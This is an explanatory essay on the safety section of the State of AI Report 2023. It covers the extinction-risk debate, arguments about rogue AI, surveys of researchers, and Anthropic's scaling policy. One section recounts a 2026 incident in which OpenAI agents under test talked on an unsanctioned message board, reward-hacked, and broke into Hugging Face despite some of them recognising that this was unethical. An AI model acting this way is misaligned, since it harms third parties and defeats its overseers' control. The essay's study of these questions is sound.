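# The State of AI Report 2023 on existential risk and AI safety

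## The report and its safety section

The State of AI Report is a free yearly slide deck on artificial intelligence (AI) that the investor Nathan Benaich has published since 2018. The sixth edition came out on 12 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release and three weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its safety section takes up 18 of the 163 slides (138 to 155).

The deck mostly compiles other people's work. Benaich and a small team pick out the papers, company announcements and government decisions of the past year that they find notable, and give each a slide with a headline, a short summary and a few bullet points. Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, described the contents as "the most interesting things we've seen". A slide is therefore good evidence of what the team found notable, but its claim is only as reliable as the paper or speech behind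 it. Perrigo (2023), in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, an article for TIME, still called the series "a popular bellwether for the AI industry".

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and is the basis of chatbots and AI agents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In October 2023, the main example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as a dystopia that never ends. The safety section also covers catastrophes that are not existential, such as a disaster that kills millions but from which humanity recovers.

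### Authors, reviewers and interests

Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and life science companies. Three colleagues from the firm worked on the 2023 edition. Othmane Sebbouh was a doctoral student in machine learning, and Corina Gurau had been an applied scientist at Wayve, a self-driving company. Alex Chalmers had come from Milltown Partners, where the clients included AI labs. The safety section reports on the labs' safety promises, but Benaich, its lead author, gains when AI companies do well, and Chalmers had advised labs.

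The authors disclosed this, but in little detail. On slide 160 they said they were investors in or advisers to "a number of" the companies whose work they cited, and referred readers to Air Street's portfolio page for the names. Three editions later, Benaich (2026) mentioned several holdings, including Wayve, in the main text of *State of AI Report 2026*. The publisher, State of AI, describes the series as independent and distinct from vendor-sponsored reports. That may well be right about sponsorship, but the authors still had their own investments. It is hard to tell which way those investments would bias them. An investor has a reason to play down dangers that invite regulation, and also a reason to stress how powerful the technology is.

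Twenty-five people reviewed the 2023 deck before publication, up from six the year before. The authors thanked them by name but didn't give their affiliations or say who had checked which slides, so a reader cannot tell how many of them knew the safety literature.

Ian Hogarth, also an investor, co-wrote earlier editions, including that of 2022, but was not named on the title page of this one. Benaich (2023) explained in the launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, that Hogarth had stepped back to chair the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which the safety section mentions. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), Hogarth held shares in four companies within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth gave up the first three holdings at a price fixed as of June 2023, to avoid profiting from events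 after the appointment, and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth.

### Safety in earlier editions

State of AI (2021) had no safety section. Its politics chapter had five slides on the subject, which included a survey in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, and the report team's own count of people working on alignment. A year later, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) had a 13-slide section on safety.

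The safety section first appeared in State of AI (2022), whose landing page advertised "a new Safety section". The landing page for the *State of AI Report 2023* (2023) used the same words, apparently left over from the year before, although the section was then in its second year.

A better-known figure from 2022 also needs correcting. The launch post *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers were working at large AI labs, against under 100 in the previous edition. The slide behind the estimate gives 300 as the number of researchers working full-time on AI safety, with no restriction to large labs. The earlier figure covered only long-term alignment research at seven organisations, some of them academic. The two figures therefore don't show that large labs tripled their safety staff in a year. A separate count, the *AI Safety Field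 Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), supports the wider reading of the 300 figure. Its author had estimated the whole technical field at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, plus 100 people in non-technical work. (By 2025 the estimates were 600 and 500.) The field was probably growing in 2022, but its growth rate can't be calculated from the report's two figures.

### Slides 138 to 155

In the executive summary the 2023 team reduced the safety section to three claims:

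- The debate about existential risk had reached the mainstream for the first time and had intensified.
- Many high-performing models were easy to "jailbreak", that is, to talk out of their safety rules. Researchers were looking for alternatives to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the usual way of training such rules in.
- The most capable models were becoming harder to evaluate consistently.

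Only the first is about existential risk. The other two are about products that people were already using.

After a title slide, the section opens with a warning to take everything in it "with a grain of salt", because the subject involves forecasts about systems that are almost black boxes and because there was "no consensus about the actual risks" over any reasonable time horizon. Below the warning, slide 139 shows a figure from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The slide names the four categories of risk with little explanation, so readers need the paper for a fuller account.

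*Malicious use* covers deliberate harm done with AI. The authors worry most about biological weapons. They estimate that some 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could give many more people the same ability. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers switched a drug-design system's goal from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. The system generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents within six hours. The category also includes propaganda, mass surveillance and the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents.

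An *AI race* can cause harm without anyone intending it. Armies and companies that fear losing to a rival deploy AI systems before they are safe, or hand over decisions to them, although everyone would be better off going slower. The authors fear that military competition could lead to automated retaliation that escalates before a human can step in, and that commercial competition could lead to mass unemployment and a growing dependence on AI systems.

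*Organizational risks* are accidents like Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster. A lab with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous model, lose it to thieves, or ignore staff who raise concerns.

*Rogue AIs* are systems that their makers can no longer control. A system can go rogue through what Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming, in which it pushes a flawed objective to an extreme. Researchers who study training and testing call much the same thing reward hacking. The paper also describes goals that drift, systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and systems that only appear to be under control.

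Hendrycks and colleagues sort these categories by cause, not by likelihood: the first is intentional, the race is structural, accidents are accidental, and rogue behaviour is internal to the AI. They write for a general audience, illustrate the risks with invented stories, and concede that some of their scenarios rule each other out. The taxonomy is useful as a list of things that might go wrong, but it is not evidence that any of them will. All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind one of the public statements on extinction that appear two slides later. The grain of salt is therefore good advice, since the 2023 deck took its categories from one of the parties to the dispute it was describing.

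The next five slides cover the dispute and its effects. Slides 140 and 141 show concern about extinction spreading to the press and to senior researchers, with two open letters as the main evidence. Slide 142 presents the sceptics' views. Slide 143 covers governments, with a new AI security centre at the US National Security Agency and hearings in the Senate. On slide 144 the authors asked whether x-risk had drawn attention away from AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, and noted that papers on ethics still far outnumbered papers on extreme risk.

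Slide 145 covers Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans for handling extreme risks. Slide 146 covers whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it for other purposes, whereas a company that offers access only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut users off. Developers' precautions varied widely. Meta released Llama 2 with a guide to responsible use and made users sign an agreement against malicious purposes, though the report's authors doubted that anybody would enforce it. Adept released its Persimmon model with no safety training.

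The section becomes technical from slide 147, which covers Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a New York Times columnist that it wanted to be alive and that his marriage was unhappy. Slide 148 collects ways to jailbreak models. Slide 149 lists problems with RLHF that its critics consider fundamental, and slides 150 and 151 present two families of alternatives: bringing human preferences into the first stage of training, and having a model criticise its own answers against written principles. Slide 152 covers a problem with supervision. If people need an AI assistant to judge work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to check, they must first judge the assistant, and may need another assistant for that. The last three slides cover checking each step of a model's reasoning, using GPT-4 to explain the inner workings of smaller models, and tests that give inconsistent results.

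Leaving out the title slide, the section has one slide of taxonomy, five on the debate and on governments, two on companies and nine on technical research. The headline claim about existential risk is the least technical part of the section, and the nine research slides do little to test it. They document models that misbehave or that people can trick, and methods that might help. Linking these findings to extinction requires a further argument about what much more capable systems would do with the same flaws. The report comes closest to making that argument on slide 147, where it attributes to "many safety researchers" the view that deceptive or flattering answers could hide malicious intentions.

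The rest of the section also covers the taxonomy's categories unevenly. Jailbreaks are relevant to malicious use, and the slides on RLHF and supervision are relevant to rogue AI. Racing has no slide of its own in this section, although the politics chapter has several on the contest between the United States and China over chips.

The safety section was five slides longer than in the previous report, but the rest of the deck also grew, so the section's share stayed at about 11%.

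| | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety slides, with title slide | 13 of 114 | 18 of 163 |
| Technical slides, without title slide | 6 of 12 | 9 of 17 |
| Opening | Warnings from Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky | Taxonomy from Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Main non-technical theme | Too few people and too little money | A public quarrel, and the first official responses |
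| Slide for sceptics | None | One |
| Treatment of RLHF | A key method for aligning models | A method with fundamental problems |

The tone changed in 2023. In 2022, Benaich and Hogarth described safety as "extremely neglected" and gave one slide to the field's small workforce and another to its small budget. The 2023 report had neither slide, and according to its launch post, safety had "shed its status as the unloved cousin of the AI research world".

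### Two safety forecasts

Every edition ends with forecasts for the coming year, and the next one grades them. The 2022 list of nine had two on safety.

The first prediction was that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year, as awareness of the risk spread. The 2023 team graded it a success, citing only that Anthropic, "an AI research and safety company", had raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. The investor was Amazon, and Axios' *Amazon makes billion-dollar AI move with Anthropic* (2023) reported an initial commitment of $1.25 billion. Both figures are well above $100 million, but the word "dedicated" is harder to justify, because Anthropic builds frontier models and sells access to them. Axios introduced it as a top competitor to OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023)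 reported that the money would help with the huge costs of training and running massive models. Anthropic wrote that training state-of-the-art models takes extensive resources, and that Amazon's money and chips would let it keep advancing "the frontier of AI safety and research".

Counting Anthropic's fundraising as safety funding was at least consistent with the 2022 deck, where a footnote had already done so while counting that of rivals such as Cohere and Inflection as capabilities funding. But by that count the forecast was close to a safe bet, since Anthropic alone had raised $124 million by the autumn of 2021. The 2022 deck also introduced Conjecture, a London start-up, as the first well-funded company "purely focusing on AGI alignment" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the board), which implies that Anthropic did not focus purely on alignment.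 The 2021 report had put the share of Anthropic's staff working on long-term alignment at 42%, the highest of any organisation it looked at but still less than half.

A more generous reading of the forecast would count spending on alignment work at any organisation. It is quite possible that Anthropic spent more than $100 million this way, since that would take just over 8% of Amazon's first $1.25 billion. But the State of AI Report gave no such breakdown, and its forecast was about organisations.

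The second forecast was that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs, where containment rules get stricter as the pathogens get more dangerous. The team graded the forecast a failure because, although calls for regulation had grown much louder, they had found no politician who backed that model. Anthropic had by then voluntarily adopted graded safety levels, but this didn't fulfil the forecast, which required a politician's support.

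Air Street Press (2023) counted five of the year's nine forecasts as hits, including the one on alignment. The publisher's running scorecard, State of AI's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), still lists the alignment forecast as a hit.

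## The dispute over extinction risk

The first of the two open letters on slide 141 called for drastic action without mentioning extinction, while the second mentioned extinction but called for almost no action.

### Two open letters

The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It was published on 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, and asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs wouldn't agree to this quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

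On slide 141, Benaich called this letter the "main flashpoint" of the debate about existential risk. That fairly describes its effect, but the text is broader. It warns of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", and does not use the word "extinction".

The slide also describes the signatories as 30,000 "researchers and industry figures". Anyone could sign online, so the figure includes signatories who may not have been either. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but did not give the professors' subjects. It also admitted that people had maliciously added false names before the launch. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a higher count of more than 50,000 signatures in under two months.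 The slide's figure of 30,000 may cover only the names the institute had checked and posted.

Struckman and Kupiec, of MIT, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Many wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed despite disagreeing "with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it makes the slide's headline, "senior AI figures rallying to the cause", look too simple. The Decoder listed Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, among the signatories.

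The second letter was a single 22-word sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, like pandemics and "nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 30 May 2023). Benaich slightly misquotes the last phrase as "nuclear wars". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but Meta's leaders did not.

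Benaich called the statement "milder". Its demands were milder, since a lab could sign it without changing anything, but its claim about the danger was stronger. The slide also attributes the lab leaders' signatures to "growing community pressure" without giving evidence.

### From sub-goals to control

Hinton and Bengio both argue that an AI system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton gives the example of someone who wants to get to the airport and forms a sub-goal, such as finding a taxi. He argues that an AI system that can form sub-goals will learn that getting more control makes almost every other goal easier to achieve. Hinton set aside the question of sentience because his argument doesn't depend on it. According to MIT Sloan, he added that if such systems get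 "carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble".

The longer version is by Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay of May 2023. Its main steps are:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can.
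3. Engineers already train goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success by trial and error. Given the first two steps, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
4. Such a system must work out its own sub-goals, and understanding and controlling its surroundings is useful for many of them.
5. Unless its goals guarantee human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm to people who compete with it for resources or get in its way.

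In Bengio's example, someone asks an AI system to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and nobody defined harm clearly enough.

Bengio concludes only that this could happen, and describes several ways it might. The simplest is that a genocidal person builds such a system on purpose once the method is public. Competition between armies or companies might also produce one by accident. Bengio answers the objection that researchers may learn to align AI in time by saying that they haven't yet, and that a slight misalignment matters more as the system grows more powerful. He compares AI systems to corporations, which society tells to maximise profit within the law, but which lobby to change the law when they are powerful.

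The five steps do not account for people defending themselves with their own AI, which might be almost as capable as the rogue system. A catastrophe therefore also requires the rogue system to overcome these defenders. Whether it could depends on who gets the best systems first and whether attack is easier than defence, and neither follows from the argument about sub-goals.

Slide 141 accurately sums up the sub-goal argument in one sentence, but it omits deliberate misuse and Bengio's uncertainty. In the abstract of *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio wrote that superhuman abilities might be a few years or decades away, and that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

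### The sceptics' case

Benaich gave the critics one slide, made up mostly of short quotations. The critics objected for different reasons. Some thought AI was too weak to be dangerous, some thought the argument was badly formed, and some thought talk of extinction obscured serious harm that AI was already doing.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that no existing model or technique could pose an extinction risk, even if one extrapolated far ahead using scaling laws (the regularities by which models improve with more data and computing power). This argument drew on his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which held that being good at many tasks is different from being able to learn new ones efficiently, and that enough training data can give a system the first ability. Bengio agreed that no AI system in 2023 posed an extinction risk, but the two disagreed about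 the future. Chollet's claim about the future was bold because it covered every technique then known, at any scale. Progress since then has weakened it. By 2026, Benaich was describing tests in mathematics, science and coding that were meant to last for years, but on which models had come close to the maximum score within months. Such results make it harder to be confident that known techniques will never produce a model that poses an extinction risk, although high scores don't in themselves make a model dangerous.

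Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He objected that it was premature to discuss making human-level AI safe until someone had a basic design for an AI as capable as a dog. Engineers normally make a machine safe by studying its particular faults, which is hard to do before the machine has a design. The reply is that waiting may be too risky. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said that software developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI we might "only have one shot at getting something right".

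In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis behind extinction risk was and what would falsify it. He also called it a category error to expect AI to want to kill people, since evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival. Hinton's argument answers the second objection, because a system that seeks control as a means to another goal needs no survival instinct. The first is harder to answer. Only a proof of impossibility would refute the claim that a rogue AI could be built, and people who believe it can always postpone the predicted date. But the same standard would also rule out confident claims that advanced AI will be safe, and governments prepare for nuclear war even though they cannot test it by experiment.

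Joelle Pineau, another senior leader at Meta, called the discourse "unhinged" and objected that an infinite cost makes it impossible to discuss any other outcome rationally. She is right about the arithmetic. Expected harm is probability multiplied by harm, so if extinction is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is as bad as an even chance, and either outweighs every benefit of AI. But the harm can be treated as finite. If extinction means eight billion deaths, a 1% chance of it means 80 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight, so the probability matters again. The Center for AI Safety also treats extinction as one large risk among others when it compares it with pandemics and nuclear war. Pineau's objection still applies to those who count all the people who might ever live, because the numbers then get so large that tiny probabilities dominate.

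The pause letter had drawn the last group on the slide into the dispute. Its first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models. The four replied that the letter misdirected attention. They argued that the harms were already happening and came from companies' decisions, not from imaginary "digital minds". They pointed to exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. A regulator who accepts this argument can look at what a company did and whom it affected, without forecasting anything. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported rules on present harms, including the EU's AI Act.

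Slide 142 represents each position recognisably, but it includes no replies and doesn't show how much the critics disagree with one another. Andreessen wanted companies to build AI as fast as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what Gebru and Bender wanted. Benaich mentioned that some critics questioned the motives of those who warn about extinction, but didn't point out that the critics' motives can be questioned too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and LeCun and Pineau worked for one. The lab leaders who signed the extinction statement also worked for AI companies.

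On slide 143, Benaich stretches the evidence when he writes that the debate had spread to lawmakers and the national security world. Neither the US National Security Agency's new centre nor the warning that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Senate was about AI escaping human control. The agency set up the centre to deal with foreign intelligence threats and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and the severe danger Amodei described was that AI might help people make biological weapons.

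### A partial test in July 2026

Some steps of the argument for extinction risk are testable even if its conclusion isn't, which partly answers Andreessen's challenge. Researchers can check whether systems form harmful sub-goals that nobody gave them. OpenAI unintentionally ran such a test in July 2026.

While OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benaich, citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that they ran code on 41 production machines, got access to credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating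 on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how it was scoring them. This is reward hacking, or pursuing the score instead of the task. Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their remit but joined anyway.

This is good evidence for the fourth step of Bengio's argument. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They cooperated in large numbers to do so because access to its systems looked useful for their goal. The attack also weakens LeCun's objection, since a system that can do this is mature enough for researchers to study how it goes wrong, whether or not it is a step towards human-level AI.

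It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were operating with reduced safeguards and sought information about a test. METR's findings don't suggest that they sought control for its own sake or had any plan that would outlast the evaluation. Extinction would require systems that keep such goals for long periods, resist all attempts to stop them and can defeat everyone else's defences.

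The incident offers a small amount of mixed evidence on that last point. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to examine the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. So the defenders did have AI, consistent with the objection to Bengio's argument, but the filters had kept them from using the models they tried first.

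### What AI researchers believe

The famous figures on either side may not represent AI researchers in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's point that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. Many therefore accepted the concern without knowing one of the main arguments for it by name.

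A much larger survey took place in the same month as the 2023 report's publication. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave different respondents different versions of the question about extinction:

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median probability |
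|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |

The third cause is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median was twice as high, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the wording affected their answers. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, so 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone. An earlier round in 2022, with 738 respondents, also produced medians of 5% and 10%.

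These surveys show that taking the risk seriously and thinking extinction probably wouldn't happen were both common among AI researchers. They can't show how large the risk is, since no one has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The statement on slide 139 that there was "no consensus" on the risks fits the survey results. Slides 141 and 142 show prominent people at either end of the debate and leave out the large group in between.

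### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The publication counts on slide 144, with ethics papers still well ahead, show that research on present harms had continued. They don't show whether existential risk had "stolen the spotlight", because the critics were complaining about the attention of politicians and the press, and because there might have been even more ethics papers without the competition.

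Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim more directly. In three experiments, 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. Legislators' time and research budgets are more limited, and experiments with headlines can't measure whether concern about catastrophe diverts them from immediate harms.

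There is little sign that the extinction debate attracted much money. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) put the combined 2025 spending of 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, less than the leading labs spent in a day.

### How the debate changed after 2023

In the report's later editions, the debate fades and then returns in another form. Benaich (2024), in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024*, wrote that talk of existential risk had "cooled off", especially after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and then had to take him back. A slide in State of AI (2024) described the labs' change of tone as a move from "AI is dangerous" to "Plz use my app".

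Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* attributed the cooling partly to the success of those who had raised the alarm, since governments had set up safety institutes and labs were publishing far more safety research. It also cited companies' need to make money, Donald Trump's return to power and predictions of harm that hadn't come true. It described AI agents as still "too brittle" for many of the sophisticated attacks people had feared. That assessment was reasonable at the time, but the attack on Hugging Face overturned it within two years.

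The 2025 edition was similar. ArnoldIT's *A Positive State of AI* (2025) quotes its launch post as saying that the debate "has cooled" and given way to concrete questions about reliability and security. Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, listed some of those questions, such as whether a model could hide an unwanted action. Several of them are testable parts of the sub-goal argument. Part of the worry had become a subject of laboratory research, though a reader could take the edition to mean that the worry had gone away.

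By 2026 the safety news was about an actual attack. Benaich described Amodei and employees of leading labs calling for slower gains in capability and for international coordination, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some research. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar three years earlier, but now the request came from people building the systems. Yet Benaich doesn't mention extinction in his launch essay. He asks practical questions about who can order a pause, what would allow work to restart and how anyone could check.

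Most of the people on slides 141 and 142 have held to their positions. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a new Future of Life Institute statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. Bengio also chairs an international review of the evidence. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers from 29 countries. Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group set up in 2025 to oppose strict AI regulation. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats predictions of doom and of utopia as two forms of the same hype. LeCun, who has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start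 a company that builds AI on a different design.

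## Company policies and the Bletchley summit

In October 2023, no British or American law limited how dangerous a model a company could train. The main protection was companies' own promises, and people disagreed about how far those promises could be relied on.

Companies can write voluntary commitments quickly and update them in weeks, while legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and as Benaich noted on slide 124, legislators were still adding rules for general-purpose models in 2023. But a company can also weaken its policy when keeping it becomes expensive, and a careful company may lose business to rivals that made no commitments. A law covers all of them, at least within one country, provided that legislators know what to require.

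### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Slide 145 credits DeepMind with a workflow for testing models, but the paper that presents it, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), also had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do such harm, for example through cyberattacks or help with weapons, and an alignment evaluation tests whether it is inclined to. The paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it were misused or had harmful goals.

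Their workflow has four stages:

1. Before training a new model, the developer tests earlier and smaller ones and forecasts what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it pauses, looks for the cause, and changes the training method or settles for a weaker model.
3. Before release, outside researchers and independent auditors test the model as well. The developer decides whether to release it and under what restrictions, and starts on a small scale.
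4. After release, the developer monitors the model, tests it again after major updates, and restricts or withdraws it if necessary.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation has limits. Testers can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. Developers who train a model to pass the tests make them worthless, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. A badly run test can also cause harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The paper described evaluation as necessary but not sufficient, and suggested that governments make external audits compulsory.

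The slide's headline, that labs "are building in their own mitigations", overstates this example because the paper was a proposal, and Google DeepMind did not publish its own policy until May 2024.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had gone further with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). The policy ties precautions to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories.

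| Level | Which models | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate on their own | Security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to break; expert attempts at misuse must fail |
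| ASL-4 | Left for Anthropic to define before training an ASL-3 model | Left open |

Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the danger threshold. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore be tested again after a fourfold increase, before it reached the threshold.

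If a model set off the alarm and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and continue. If the danger was close, it would wait until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Slide 145 reports the commitment accurately but omits that Anthropic's board could amend the policy and that the company could foresee loosening it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

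### What became of the promise

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions in under three years. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a broader judgement, doubled the three-month interval and dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) also chose to disclose small lapses from the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer.

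In 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before reaching the one below, and it no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May.

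Anthropic (2026) replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. The company gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results. Governments had done little, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

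In the latest version, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic must match them. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it no longer promises to.

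The new policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and grade itself against a public list of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company dropped the pause commitment without lowering any existing protection.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outside observers nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. The employee who led the rewrite answered in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was bound by those commitments. The 2023 text only partly supports this defence. Anthropic could always amend the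 policy, but the emergency clause required consultation with governments and concerned an imminent global catastrophe, which would not have included ordinary competition.

The episode supports sceptics of self-regulation, since Anthropic withdrew its strongest promise before reaching the levels at which that promise would have been hardest to keep. The policy may still have been useful. Anthropic says it had to build filters against weapons requests because of the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

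### The Frontier Model Forum and open weights

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to promote responsible development and share knowledge with policymakers. Slide 127 presents it as an attempt by the largest labs to fill a vacuum governments had left. The forum can spread good testing methods, but it consists of the companies concerned and cannot make a member stop.

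Meta, which joined only in 2024, was the most prominent company publishing its models' weights. Supporters of open weights argue that researchers can examine the models properly and that a few companies shouldn't control the technology. The main objection is that a release can't be undone. Withdrawing a dangerous model, the last stage of Shevlane and colleagues' workflow, is impossible once thousands of people have copies. Anthropic also assumed in its 2023 policy that anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of what the original training cost.

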